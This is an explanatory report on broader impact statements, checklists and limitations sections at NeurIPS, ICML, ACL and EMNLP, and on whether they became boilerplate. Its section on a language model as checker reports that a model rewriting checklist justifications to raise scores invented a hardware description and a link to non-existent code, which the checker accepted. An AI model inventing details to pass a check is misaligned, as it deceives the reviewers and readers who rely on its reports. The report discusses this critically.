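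The statements ranged from specific to vague. One included a detailed account of how the paper's method might affect parole decisions. In others, authors described the environmental impact of the neural networks they had already trained. In the vaguer statements, authors named a field such as psychophysics without explaining what their work would do there, or wrote that the consequences depended on the application and were therefore hard to discuss. In 193 of the 300 statements (64%), authors indicated who might be affected, but the researchers accepted a mention of healthcare as enough. Only 31 statements dealt with when the effects might arrive, and most of those only distinguished immediate effects from later ones.

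Many authors who discussed benefits at length added a short caveat at the end. One team working on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, ended by saying that any such method might find military uses and that theirs was "no exception". By the team's own account, that sentence fits every paper in the field, so it fails the swap test. Other authors wrote that their work improved on existing methods without making anything new possible, and so was unlikely to help anyone misuse them. This may well be true of a particular paper, but if the author of every small improvement relies on it, the statements will never cover the improvements' combined effect.

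Authors were better at describing technical uncertainty. They warned that their guarantees held only under certain assumptions, that an approximation could fail without warning, or that a system might behave unpredictably once in use. One team, whose algorithm helps plan community health workers' visits, noted that a worker's data-entry mistake could lead to a wrong recommendation. A user can act on such a warning, for example by adding a check on the data. Many of the other warnings described the technical fault but only hinted at who might suffer from it. Still, system failure is a central topic for a safety section, though a marginal one for a statement about society, so on this point the 2020 evidence is more encouraging for a safety section than the overall picture suggests.

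Some authors chose topics far from social consequences. The most common topic was efficiency, in 30% of statements, ahead of bias and fairness (24%), robustness and reliability (21%) and privacy (19%). Efficiency is usually a selling point of the method. Some authors connected it to effects outside the laboratory, such as lower energy use, but others discussed it only as a technical merit. Effects on jobs and on the media, including deepfakes and fake news, each came up in about 6% of statements.

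Authors gave the least detail on how to mitigate harms. In 62 statements (21%), they suggested ways to use AI safely or more effectively, such as checking that a model's assumptions hold for the task, having a person review its output, or developing ways to detect deepfakes. In 72 statements they indicated who should act, and in 22 they made a recommendation without assigning it to anyone. Even if those two groups don't overlap, more than two-thirds of the statements contained no recommendation.

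The recommendations were mostly about the future and often addressed to other people, such as practitioners, companies, policymakers or the research community at large. A few authors took on a task themselves, such as joining policy discussions about their technology. A safety section would also require authors to report what they had already done about the risks. The 2020 rule did not require this, so it is unclear whether the authors had done nothing or had just not thought to mention it.

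Authors also had little time to respond to the requirement, which NeurIPS announced in February for papers due in early June. Nanayakkara and colleagues concluded that most authors had probably written their statements near the end of the project, because the statements described the consequences of finished work. Some of that lateness was specific to the first year, since by a second year authors would have known about the statement when they started.

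### What the authors thought of it

Abuhamad and Rheault (2020), in *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*, asked researchers how they had approached the broader impact statement. The two worked at Element AI, a company in Montreal, and circulated an anonymous online survey of multiple-choice and open questions through email lists, Slack channels and social media. Fifty people responded, 37 of whom had submitted a paper to NeurIPS that year. Most respondents were academics, and a third were graduate students.

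Of those 37, 31 had written the statement without help from outside the author team. In this survey, as mentioned earlier, most authors spent less than two hours on the task, and just under half spent less than one. Almost half said that it had not been challenging, which could mean that they had little to report or that they had not tried very hard. One respondent admitted, "I wasn't particularly rigorous about it."

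More than three-quarters of the submitters believed that the statements had not affected the decisions on their papers. Almost 90% found it unclear how reviewers would judge whether a statement was adequate. Both views fit the official instructions. Most of those who had spent less than an hour on their statement got their papers accepted, so they would have learned from experience that a quick statement did no harm.

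Of all respondents, 44% thought that "broader impact" was the right way to frame the requirement and 56% did not. Some supporters valued having to think about the effects of their research. Critics called it another burden on overworked people, or said that they weren't qualified to judge. "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels," wrote one. A similar argument had started as soon as NeurIPS announced the rule. VentureBeat reported at the time that Roger Grosse, of the Vector Institute in Toronto, complained that it would trivialise important issues. Deborah Raji, then at New York University's AI Now Institute, called it a step in the right direction and attributed some of the alarm to training. She said her own education had given her hardly any vocabulary for the subject.

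The sample is too small to support fine distinctions. Even if the 37 submitters had been chosen at random, the true figure behind "three-quarters" could be anywhere from about 60% to 90%. In fact, they chose to follow a link, so people with strong feelings about the requirement are probably overrepresented.

When asked in the survey what would have helped most, 92% of respondents wanted examples of good statements. But one respondent made the argument from imitation in the rule's first year, expecting the statements "to become pro forma with time" because authors could look at earlier papers for inspiration. The conflict between these answers is the survey's most useful finding on decay. A second and third year under the same rule would have shown whether newcomers mostly learned from the examples or mostly copied them.

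### Why the separate statement lasted one year

In March 2021 the next programme chairs replaced the separate section with a checklist. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021) explained in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* that they had read survey feedback from the 2020 authors, followed a workshop discussion on broader impacts and looked at what other communities were doing. Authors wanted more guidance on responsible research and more freedom in how they wrote about it. The chairs also wanted them to consider this early, while writing the paper. The new rule therefore let authors discuss harms wherever in the paper it made most sense, but the discussion now counted towards the page limit.

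UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public funder of research, had similarly stopped asking grant applicants for a separate "Pathways to Impact" document. Prunkl and colleagues report that it wanted applicants to build impact into the project proposal itself.

The withdrawal doesn't prove that the statements had turned into boilerplate, and the chairs didn't complain that they had. They called the 2020 changes "a huge step forward" and presented the checklist as building on them. They had also decided before Nanayakkara and colleagues or Ashurst and colleagues published their analyses, so they can't have relied on either. Hostility from authors may have contributed, as Ashurst and colleagues suggest, since the chairs cited author feedback among their reasons. But authors may dislike a requirement whether or not they answer it well.

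Littman had told VentureBeat that norms for the statements would take shape "over the next several conferences", but the requirement lasted for only one. The short paragraphs, missing remedies and lean towards good news therefore show the quality of first attempts, written by authors who had known about the rule for less than four months and had a single official example to follow. Researchers would have needed a comparable set from 2021 to find out whether the statements would have improved or got worse with practice. The new rule made that set hard to assemble because authors no longer had to put their discussion of harms in one labelled place.

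## NeurIPS since 2021: a checklist and ethics review

The checklist that replaced the broader impact statement has one item on the work's effects on society. Authors also answer questions about their proofs, experiments, data, code and treatment of human subjects. NeurIPS still used the checklist in 2026, so it has lasted much longer than the statement did.

### From a prose statement to a question

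NeurIPS's *Checklist* (2021) included the question "Did you discuss any potential negative societal impacts of your work?" Authors answered yes, no or n/a, and could choose to add a short justification and point to a section of the paper. Beygelzimer and colleagues wanted to place "minimal burden" on authors, and told them that "yes" was generally better than "no" but that "no" was not a ground for rejection. They put the questions in the paper template so that authors would notice them before the last evening of writing. Authors could leave the checklist out of the final version of an accepted paper.

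The rule has since become stricter. NeurIPS (2026) asks in its template whether the paper discusses "both potential positive societal impacts and negative societal impacts". Authors must justify every answer, even N/A, in one or two sentences. The checklist goes after the references and any appendix, outside the page limit. NeurIPS desk-rejects papers that lack it and publishes the final checklist with the paper.

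| Answer | What the author claims | What the author should add |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | The paper discusses good and bad effects on society | Where to find the discussion |
| No | The paper doesn't discuss them | Why not |
| N/A | The work has no effect on society | Why it has none |

A reader can check a "yes" by turning to the section, but one vague sentence about malicious users is enough to make it true. N/A is the strongest claim of the possible answers, although many theorists who choose it presumably mean only that they can't foresee an effect.

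The guidance under the question is more useful than the question itself. NeurIPS tells authors to consider the harms a technology could cause when it works as intended, when it gives wrong results, and when it is misused. For the coding agent described at the start, those harms might be lost jobs for junior programmers, deleted files and malware. An author who considered each of these would have the outline of a decent safety section.

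The next item is even closer to a safety section. NeurIPS asks whether the paper describes safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse, and N/A means the paper poses no such risk. However, the item covers only what the authors release, so a team that publishes a dangerous technique without any code or model could answer N/A in good faith.

### Who checks the answers

NeurIPS assigns nobody to verify the checklist. In the template, it tells authors that it will ask reviewers to use the answers "as one of the factors in their evaluation", but in the 2026 handbook it only tells reviewers to "feel free to use" the checklist as a tool. In separate guidance on scoring, NeurIPS (2026) explains what quality, clarity, significance and originality mean for five types of paper, without mentioning the checklist or harm to society. Reviewers must say on their form whether the authors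 adequately addressed the "limitations and implications" of the work, but those who are satisfied need only enter "yes".

A determined reviewer can still act on an empty answer. The handbook lists unaddressed ethical considerations among the reasons for the lowest score. It also says reviewers should report problems to the area chair, such as a paper that ignores the harmful uses of its method, and that this may lead to a revision or a rejection.

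In terms of the earlier toy model, an author who omits the checklist will almost certainly lose the whole paper, but one who fills it in badly will probably lose nothing. Authors therefore have strong reason to include it and little reason to take care over it. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) and *FormCoach* (2025) both still have NeurIPS's instructions for completing the form at the head of their checklists. The 2026 template includes an instruction to delete them. Leaving them in is a sign of haste, though it proves nothing about the answers.

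### What authors wrote once the statement was optional

Under the 2021 rule, most authors wrote nothing about social impact. Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022), in *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, searched that year's accepted papers and their appendices for phrases such as "societal impact". They found a discussion in 768 papers, or 32.9%. To check for misses, they read 12 of the other 1,566 papers and found none. With so small a sample, the search could still have missed discussions in up to 22% of the 1,566, which would raise the overall share to about 48%.

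The rule had changed since 2020, so the fall isn't decay. But it suggests that many authors in 2020 wrote about impact mainly because they had to. The 2021 chairs raised the page limit from eight to nine and encouraged authors to use the extra space for societal impacts, but most seem to have used it for other things.

Liu and colleagues then closely read a random sample of 231 discussions to see whether authors thought they had any control over the harms they described, and whom they held responsible. In 33 discussions (14%), authors attributed the danger to malicious users. In 41 (18%), they attributed it to someone applying the method in the wrong setting or to the wrong task. Either may describe the risk fairly, but both place the cause outside the authors' work.

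Authors also left it to others to prevent harm. Some told practitioners to be careful but did not say how. Others deferred the problem to future research, or wrote that their method only shared the problems of its field. One team wrote that clustering methods in general raise fairness and privacy issues and that its own method added no new ones. Liu and colleagues give no counts for these patterns. The last argument, that the risks are inherited, also appeared in the sampling papers discussed earlier.

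Only 26 of the 231 discussions (11%) proposed a way to reduce a harm, and in five (2%) the authors had already carried one out. In one of those five, a team worried about the energy used to train large models had devised an approximation that needed much less computation. The 2% figure is the most discouraging result in the study for a safety section, in which authors must report what they did about the risks. It is low partly because NeurIPS encouraged authors to discuss mitigation but did not require them to do any.

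### How ethics review worked in 2021

The other check on authors was ethics review. In 2021 NeurIPS recruited 105 ethics reviewers and sent them every flagged paper, including those likely to fail on technical grounds. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) reported that reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions, or 2.9%. NeurIPS accepted eight papers on condition that the authors dealt with the ethical problem, and all eight eventually appeared. It rejected one on ethical grounds because the authors could not have made the necessary changes in time. Ethics review therefore led to conditional acceptance or rejection for about one submission in a thousand.

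Whether a paper received a flag depended heavily on who read it. Only eight papers received flags from more than one reviewer. That year NeurIPS also gave 882 papers to two separate committees. One committee flagged 23 of them and the other 22, but only three papers were on both lists. Using the same experiment, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) estimated in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* that rerunning the review would replace about half of the accepted papers. By the same calculation, it would replace almost 90% of the flagged ones.

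The specialists disagreed too. When two ethics reviewers read the same paper, they split on whether it had an ethical issue in 26% of cases, and both found no issue in about 35%. In about 35% of cases, they also disagreed about whether the authors had adequately acknowledged the problem. Such disagreement would also weaken the random audits of safety sections suggested earlier. Clearer criteria might help, since in 2021 the reviewers were judging whole papers under new guidelines.

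Bengio and colleagues also found that the checklist did not save ethics reviewers much reading. Authors' pointers to the relevant passages "were not enough" for reviewers to judge whether a team had thought properly about harm, so they had to read the whole paper in a short time. The chairs thought reviewers would still need to read the full paper, but that designated sections on negative impact and limitations would make this easier, which is a practical argument for a labelled safety section.

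### What ethics reviewers and authors said to each other

Liu and colleagues read the 96 public ethics reviews, which covered 50 papers. The ethics reviews of another 215 papers, all rejected, stayed private, so the sample over-represents accepted papers. About a fifth of the reviews raised policy issues, such as a missing approval for research on human subjects. About 70% raised issues that needed more judgement, such as privacy or racial bias.

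The reviewers mostly asked for more writing, recommending additions in 64 reviews and removals in six. In 49 reviews they asked authors to identify or discuss a problem, and in 26 they asked them to take steps to reduce it. A typical request was for a fuller discussion of possible misuse. Reviewers occasionally went further, and one advised a team to drop its experiments on predicting whether a face is attractive.

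Authors responded to 56 of the 96 reviews, and in every response they were willing to adopt at least some of the suggestions. They also defended their work, pointing to its benefits in 15 responses and narrowing its intended uses in 12. One team explained that it had used a withdrawn image dataset simply because an earlier paper had, and promised to replace it. Across all submissions, according to Bengio and colleagues, authors responded to only 31% of ethics reviews. Many of those who didn't respond had presumably lost hope of acceptance or withdrawn their papers.

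These exchanges show that a knowledgeable reader can get authors to engage with a specific risk. But NeurIPS only checked whether authors had kept their promises if it had accepted their papers conditionally.

Later chairs tried to make the flags more useful. In 2022, reviewers flagged 419 papers in the main track. Luccioni, Raji and colleagues (2022) found no apparent ethical issue in 103 of them, according to *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process*, and more than 112 flags had no explanation. The next year's chairs required reviewers to name at least one area of concern. NeurIPS (2023) counted 395 flagged papers in the main track, a rate of 3.2%, compared with 3.5% in 2022 by its own count, which was lower than 419. The chairs took a fall in the overall rate as a sign that researchers were taking ethics more seriously, but the new form could equally explain it. Either way,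 flags are too erratic to show whether authors' statements had improved.

### A language model as checker

If reviewers lack the time to read the answers, a language model might read them instead. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of this with volunteers before the 2024 deadline. For each of the 15 questions then on the checklist, GPT-4 received the authors' answer and justification, NeurIPS's guidance and the text of the paper. It returned comments and a score, which was shown to authors as either "no concerns" or "needs improvement". Reviewers never saw the results.

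Authors made 234 submissions to the assistant, including some second submissions of the same paper. About 70% of those who completed surveys before and after using it found it useful, and the same share intended to revise their paper or checklist. Of the 35 responses that described specific changes, 14 were about expanding the justifications and six were about adding details of experiments, data or computing.

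In 40 cases, authors submitted a paper twice, so the researchers could compare the checklists. Authors had changed at least one justification in 39 of the 40 pairs and at least one answer in 22. Three changed their societal impact answer from N/A to "yes". More than half of the revised justifications had at least doubled in length. Longer justifications may be better, but on this evidence the assistant mainly improved the checklists, and its effect on the papers is uncertain.

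The assistant's ratings were also harsh and unreliable. It gave every submission at least eight "needs improvement" ratings out of 15, so a conference could hardly have used them to identify careless authors. Of 52 survey responses that described problems, 20 mentioned inaccuracy and 14 mentioned excessive strictness. In one case, the model mistook a thought experiment for a real one and requested details of the set-up. Its scores on the code of ethics question varied as much between repeated runs on one paper as between different papers. No other question had this problem, and this one is among the closest to what a safety section covers.

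Models have improved greatly since GPT-4, so these errors are weak evidence of how a checker built today would perform. The last part of the trial is more worrying. Goldberg and colleagues had another model rewrite the justifications in response to the assistant's comments, with three attempts and no changes to the papers, and scores rose on 14 of the 15 questions. In one case the rewriting model invented a description of the hardware, and in another it invented a placeholder link to non-existent code. The assistant gave both justifications full marks.

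A better checker would detect hardware that appears nowhere in the paper. A sentence such as "two of us spent a week trying to make the agent delete protected files, and failed" would be harder to check. The rest of the paper might not contradict it even if it were false, and a human reviewer couldn't confirm it either. To check such claims, a conference would have to ask for test logs or scripts along with the safety section.

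Automatic checking could catch a pasted stock paragraph, but it would do little against authors who use their own model to revise it until it passes. A conference could reasonably use a checker to help authors before submission, or to choose sections for people to read. If the checker alone decided which sections were adequate, the conference would probably get fluent text with invented details, which is worse than boilerplate because readers may believe it.

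### Short answers and few readers

The main advantages of a checklist are that it reminds authors to address specific topics and that organisers can easily enforce its inclusion. The drawback is that answers are short. Three papers from 2026 illustrate how much answers to the societal-impact question can vary, though they are not a representative sample.

*Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* (2026), a paper on statistical testing, answered "no" to the checklist question about societal impacts. It briefly mentioned one benefit, less p-hacking (trying analyses until one gives a significant result), but its checklist response said that it "did not address any negative societal impacts". The answer is honest but omits the reason that NeurIPS asks for.

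*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) answers "yes" to the checklist question on societal impacts. The justification names more reliable language models for science as a benefit but refers to harms only as "potential negative impacts". The section it cites may describe those harms, but the checklist itself doesn't identify them.

*ARA* (2026), on the automated assessment of whether research can be reproduced, has the best answer of the three. It points to a discussion of what such tools could do to the "social contract of peer-review" and of reviewers' growing use of language models. Few other papers could give that answer. But its answer to the code of ethics question says only that the authors reviewed and followed the code, which any team that complied could write. The authors can evidently be specific, so the difference probably lies in the questions, since "yes" is a complete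 answer when a conference asks whether authors complied with a code.

A larger set of answers comes from EMNLP, which published the responses to a related checklist for all its accepted papers in 2025. Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, analysed 73,922 of these responses. In the main track, they judged 44.9% of the justifications for "no" to be poor because they were brief or empty, and they found logical contradictions in 6% of checklists. They also reported that 53% of authors dismissed the potential risks of their work. Jinnath and Zhao think nobody should do so, which is too strict because some papers have no risks to report, but the contradictions are harder to excuse.

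Authors may also have a reason to tick "yes" too readily. Jinnath and Zhao cite an analysis by Magnusson and colleagues of 10,405 submissions that included a reproducibility checklist. Papers with more "yes" answers had higher acceptance rates. This may be because better papers satisfy more of the items, but authors who see the pattern could conclude that ticking "yes" improves their chances.

### Comparisons across years

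No study appears to have compared NeurIPS authors' checklist answers from one year to the next. The closest is *The ethical ambiguity of AI data enrichment* (2023), which examined papers from 2018 to 2021 that used crowdsourced workers. Few of the NeurIPS papers from 2018 and 2019 disclosed anything about research ethics. In 2020, the year of the broader impact statement, 18% discussed review by an ethics board and 12% disclosed workers' pay. The 2021 checklist included direct questions about both. Disclosure of pay rose sharply that year, but other disclosures did not increase significantly.

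That result supports asking pointed questions, at least about facts that authors can look up. Authors know what they paid, but they have to work out how someone might misuse their method. The study can't show decay, because NeurIPS changed its rules twice in the period.

Researchers could now do better by sampling answers to the societal-impact question from successive years and applying the swap test to them. The question had the same wording in 2024 and 2026, and the final checklists appear with the papers, in a fixed place and under a fixed heading.

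## ICML since 2024: a required statement with a ready-made sentence

ICML moved from questions to a required statement, the opposite of the change at NeurIPS. Its 2023 guidelines, based on the NeurIPS checklist, included a question about negative effects on society, but authors did not have to write a section on the subject. In the autumn of 2023 the next programme chairs, Kolter, Heller and colleagues, announced in *ICML 2024* that every submission would need a statement and that a new committee would handle ethics review. They also promised a template response for authors who saw no ethical implications beyond those of machine learning in general.

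ICML's 2024 call for papers required authors to describe the possible broader impact of their work in a separate section, placed before the references and outside the page limit. If the impacts were "well established" in the field, authors could paste in two sentences supplied by ICML, 32 words in all. In them, authors state that their goal is to advance machine learning and acknowledge that the work could have many consequences for society, "none which we feel must be specifically highlighted here".

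ICML let authors use the ready-made sentence but encouraged them to consider whether something did deserve discussion, warning that their choice would be visible if a reviewer later flagged the paper for ethics review.

The rule has barely changed since. In 2025 ICML added that the programme chairs could reject a paper on ethical grounds in extreme cases. It made the statement optional for position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting research. It also linked to advice on writing statements, but only on 8 May, more than three months after the submission deadline. In its 2026 call, ICML corrected "none which" to "none of which" and otherwise kept the ready-made sentence. Because the wording has stayed nearly the same for three years, ICML is one of the better places to look for decay into boilerplate.

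### What authors claim when they use it

The sentence NeurIPS offered theorists in 2020 denied any foreseeable consequence, so a reader could refute it by naming one. Authors who use ICML's sentence acknowledge that there may be many consequences, so naming one doesn't refute it. The sentence will still be true if someone uses their method for fraud a year later. A critic can only dispute the authors' judgement that nothing needed highlighting.

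ICML also offers the sentence for familiar impacts, which can be large. Everyone in the field knows that coding agents can delete files or help a novice write malware, so researchers presenting a new agent could argue that the sentence covers their paper. That would be a serious gap in a safety section. A similar opt-out for safety would need a stricter condition, such as that the work adds no risk worth testing for, and authors should have to give a reason.

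ICML's *Research Ethics* guidelines limit the permission somewhat. Authors should make a reasonable effort to identify and discuss risks directly associated with their methods, data or application, but they need not fully cover speculative uses of general-purpose methods. Authors whose datasets contain copyrighted material should also address this in the impact statement. A team that trained an image generator on copyrighted pictures and pasted in only the ready-made sentence has not followed the guidelines.

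### Official boilerplate or an honest opt-out

ICML has arguably written the boilerplate itself. The ready-made sentence fits almost any paper in the field, and newcomers see it in the template before they read any accepted papers. Using it also takes no effort, which in the earlier toy model makes authors less likely to write anything substantive. Reviewers are unlikely to make up for that, because on the 2026 form ICML asks them whether the authors have adequately discussed limitations and negative social impact, but not whether the authors were justified in using the ready-made sentence.

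The ready-made sentence may also appeal most to researchers whose impact statements would be most useful. *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact* (2025) argues that impact statements are particularly helpful for methods papers, because they can reveal effects that would otherwise go unseen. Researchers who write them can most easily tell themselves that they are just advancing the field.

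On the other reading, the sentence is an honest opt-out. Many papers have nothing particular to report, and their authors would otherwise spend an hour writing a needless paragraph about malicious actors. Readers can recognize the official sentence and skip it, whereas Ashurst and colleagues had to puzzle over dozens of ambiguous short statements. The warning also puts pressure on roughly the right people, since a team that clones voices has more reason to fear an ethics flag than a theorist does, although flags at NeurIPS were too erratic to be much of a threat.

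If the honest reading is right, the statements that authors still write themselves should be more informative on average. But that average can rise while information disappears. Take 1,000 papers, of which 300 have a particular risk to report (the numbers are invented):

| Situation | Authors using the sentence | Authors writing their own | Substantive statements | Substantive share of own statements |
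|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ready-made sentence | 0 | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |
| Only authors with nothing to report use it | 700 | 300 | 200 | 67% |
| Some authors with a risk to report also use it | 850 | 150 | 150 | 100% |

The last row is missing 50 accounts of real risks, though it looks best to a reader because every remaining statement is worth reading. The important number is how many authors with something to report used the ready-made sentence anyway.

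To test whether papers use the ready-made sentence appropriately, experts could read a random sample of papers that contain only that sentence and list any specific risks that should have been mentioned. If they found such a risk in 5% of the papers, the sentence would usually be justified, but if they found one in 40%, it would often be replacing a discussion the paper needed. It would be easier to count how often reviewers raised a harm in papers that use the sentence, and how often such papers rely on copyrighted data.

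### How to count it

There appears to be no published count of how many accepted papers use the sentence each year, but a researcher could make one from the public proceedings. They would download the final version of every main-track paper, leaving out position papers, then extract the text under the heading "Impact Statement" and search it for "must be specifically highlighted here", a phrase in both the old and the new wording. The count should separate papers that use the sentence alone from those that add something to it. Close paraphrases, which the near-duplicate test described earlier can identify, need their own category.

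A plain search would make some mistakes. *Tool-Genesis*, the March 2026 preprint whose impact statement is just the template's instructions, would count as a deliberate opt-out because those instructions include the ready-made sentence. One preprint doesn't show how often this happens. Software also misses sections that are there. When Thaeprasit and colleagues checked 136 language-technology papers that seemed to lack a required limitations section, their software had failed on 41.

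Published paper counts may be unreliable, so it is safer to count the files. ICML reports 3,260 main-track papers for 2025. For 2024, Paper Copilot's *ICML 2024 Venue Overview* lists 2,944 accepted papers but has data from the reviewing site for only 2,610. The difference is almost exactly the number of papers chosen as talks or "spotlights", so the tracker probably counted those twice.

From 2026, ICML publishes each accepted paper's submitted version and reviews alongside the final version, so researchers can see whether any authors replaced the ready-made sentence after a reviewer objected to it. Rejected papers become public only if their authors agree, so researchers could learn little about them this way.

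A rising count of papers using the official sentence would not prove decay by itself, because readers would lose nothing if authors used it in place of a vague paragraph. The researcher would also have to judge a sample of the other statements and estimate the number of substantive ones per 100 papers each year. A fall in that figure, with the mix of subjects held constant, would be decay.

### Hullman's alternative: cite the critics

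Jessica Hullman, in *A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement* (2024), joked that ICML's sentence was what she would expect authors to be thinking anyway. She proposed that authors discuss possible impacts in their section on related work and cite critical scholarship there, instead of writing down their own impressions. She gave four reasons:

1. Authors have little incentive to be frank about the harms of their own work. Critics are under less pressure to say the minimum, and citing a criticism is easier than writing one.
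2. Authors don't know how reviewers judge an impact statement, but they know what to expect if they leave out a relevant earlier paper.
3. Machine-learning researchers are trained to solve technical problems. They could start from what specialists have written about social ones and add their own thoughts only where they see a gap.
4. Authors often write the related-work section early, so some might notice a problem while they could still adjust the research. Hullman was less convinced that this would make much difference.

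Priyanka Nanayakkara, Hullman's co-author on the studies of NeurIPS statements, read a draft and pointed out that such rules are based on the assumption that authors are uniquely placed to see the harms of their work before anyone uses it. Hullman partly agreed, since authors know the details best. But she thought it contradictory to claim both that seeing the consequences takes careful thought and that people who have never considered them will describe them well.

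Her proposal would suit a safety section when the risk is already known. The team with the coding agent could cite earlier work on agents that damage files and then say whether its own agent does the same. It would work less well for a new kind of risk, because there would be nothing to cite.

A commenter on the post objected that authors would copy the citations too. At the deadline they would cite any critical paper they could find, even a bad one, and later authors would copy the citation from them. Critics would rush to write the standard critical paper on each popular method, and newer, better work would go unread. The commenter called this a recipe for "citation manufacturing and logrolling" (researchers trading citations as favours), whereas vacuous statements only waste time.

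Hullman conceded that required citations could create an industry of their own, but she was less pessimistic. Researchers doing low-risk work could presumably still opt out, and she thought some exchange between engineers and ethicists was important for truly risky work. She added that a requirement on all authors might never lead to that exchange.

The commenter is probably right about the copying. Citations would also make copying harder to spot, because a copied reference would raise a statement's specificity score without adding any information about the paper. A conference could limit this by requiring authors to explain how each criticism applies to their own method, since that explanation is much harder to copy than a reference.

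### Leaving the statement out at random

The same commenter asked what evidence there was that impact statements had done anything except pad papers, and suggested that NeurIPS could exempt a random half of its papers and check a year later whether the exempted papers' effects were any less ethical. Hullman answered that she was not advocating the statements. She saw little value in their current form, but expected the requirement to stay and wanted to make them less painful to write. She also noted that she had not concluded from her own studies that the statements don't work.

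The demand for evidence is fair, and random assignment would deal with the worst problem in this field, which is that careful authors write better statements and also do more careful research. But the trial could measure only some of the effects people hope for.

Harm is too rare to measure whether the statements reduce it. Suppose ICML had exempted half of its 6,552 accepted papers of 2026 from the requirement, that one exempt paper in 1,000 led to a serious misuse, and that writing a statement halved the risk. The exempt half would produce about three cases and the other half one or two, a difference that could easily be chance.

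Release decisions are common enough to study. Suppose 10% of exempt teams restrict access to their code or model, and writing a real statement raises this to 15%. At ICML, many authors required to include a statement would just paste in the ready-made sentence. If 60% did so and it had no effect on them, the rate in the required half would be only 12%. A conference of ICML's size would probably detect the difference, at about 2.6 times its standard error, but a careless reader would conclude that statements hardly matter, when most authors in that half had not written one.

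The trial would also miss effects on the research unless authors knew their assignment before starting the project, and it would miss changes in the field's norms, since exempt authors work alongside colleagues who still write statements. A null result would therefore show that writing one statement late in a project makes little difference to that project, which is useful to know but narrower than what the commenter wanted to find out.

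ICML could settle the dispute over its own sentence with a smaller experiment, letting a random half of authors use the sentence and requiring the other half to write their own statement, even if only a line explaining why they have nothing to report. Readers would then count the substantive statements in each half. If the true rates were 20 per 100 papers without the sentence and 15 with it, as in the first and last rows of the table, readers would need about 900 papers from each half to have a good chance of detecting the drop.

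## ACL and EMNLP since 2022: a required limitations section

Researchers in language technology have had to include a limitations section in papers for their main conferences since 2022. The rule has barely changed, and Thaeprasit and colleagues have analysed the sections year by year, so this case comes closer than any other in machine learning to a real test of whether a required section decays into boilerplate. The evidence applies only partly to safety sections, because a limitations section covers where results might not hold rather than whom the work might hurt.

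### The rule and the penalty

EMNLP 2022's call for papers required every submission to have a section titled "Limitations" between the conclusion and the references. The section did not count towards the page limit, and the organisers would automatically reject any paper without one. ACL 2023's call for papers, *Main Conference* (2022), contained the same rule. ACL Rolling Review made the section compulsory in December 2023. It also forbids authors to put new methods or results there, presumably because some had used the extra space to continue the paper.

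The ACL 2023 chairs foresaw one kind of boilerplate, warning authors that just mentioning that results were for English only "probably does not reflect what we expect". They preferred a statement that the method works mostly for languages with limited morphology (few changes in word form), like English. A researcher who works on Finnish would then have reason to expect the method to work less well.

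Organisers also tried to make it safer for authors to admit limitations. The EMNLP chairs reported in the proceedings, *The 2022 Conference on Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing*, that they had asked reviewers not to reject papers over admitted limitations without a very good reason. In *ACL'23 Peer Review Policies*, Rogers, Boyd-Graber and Okazaki argued to reviewers that later researchers need the information and that a field that rewards only good news damages its own credibility. ACL Rolling Review now lists confusing limitations with weaknesses as a common fault in reviews. In its advice to authors, it concedes that they may be afraid to be honest, but points out that it could be worse if a reviewer found a limitation they had not acknowledged.

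In the toy model, these instructions lower s, the penalty for candour. They have little effect on q, the chance that somebody notices a section without substance, because the reviewer checklist covers only whether the section is missing. As with the NeurIPS checklist, leaving the section out is much riskier than filling it with generalities.

After the first year, the EMNLP chairs called the effect of the requirement "overall positive" and found many of the sections informative. They had desk-rejected 225 of 4,190 submissions, some for a missing limitations section, but did not say how many were rejected for that reason.

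### How people and a model coded the sections

Thaeprasit and colleagues collected 16,067 limitations sections from ACL and EMNLP papers published between 2020 and 2025. The language model Gemini 2.5 Flash split each section into passages, and a second model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, labelled the passages with codes such as "data scarcity" or "high financial cost". Some codes covered material other than limitations, such as plans for future work. If no code on the list fitted, Gemini 3.1 Pro could propose a new one. The researchers worked in four rounds, the first covering 2020 to 2022 and the others one year each, and decided after every round which proposals to accept.

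To check the model, the researchers coded 150 sections themselves, with two or three people working independently on each. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance).

The alpha of 0.644 mentioned earlier means the researchers disagreed about 36% as much as they would have if they had assigned the same codes at random. When they counted the model as another coder, alpha was 0.647, so the model differed from people about as much as people differed from each other. The researchers then discussed their disagreements and agreed on a final set of codes. About 83% of the model's codes matched that set, and the model identified about 81% of the codes in it.

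Agreement between the human coders (alpha) was 0.82 for future work, 0.64 for limits of scope, and only 0.34 for "methodological constraints", the second most common type of limitation. Any trend in that type is therefore less certain.

### What the sections contained

Before the rule, fewer than one paper in ten had a limitations section. The share rose to 97.8% of accepted papers at EMNLP 2022 and 100% at EMNLP 2025. Across the seven conferences held under the rule, 95 accepted papers lacked the section. Thaeprasit and colleagues found a discussion of limitations elsewhere in 50 of those papers and none in the other 45.

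| Conference | Accepted papers with the section | Median length (words) | Types of limitation per section |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACL 2020 (no rule) | under 10% | 142 | 1.63 |
| EMNLP 2022 | 97.8% | 138 | 2.49 |
| ACL 2023 | 98.9% | 138 | 2.89 |
| EMNLP 2023 | 99.2% | 146 | 2.89 |
| ACL 2024 | 99.4% | 139 | 2.91 |
| EMNLP 2024 | 99.9% | 150 | 2.93 |
| ACL 2025 | 99.6% | 139 | 2.89 |
| EMNLP 2025 | 100% | 139 | 3.02 |

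The median length of the limitations section settled at around 140 words, almost exactly that of the typical 2020 NeurIPS impact statement. Perhaps people write about that much when a conference asks for a section without specifying a length.

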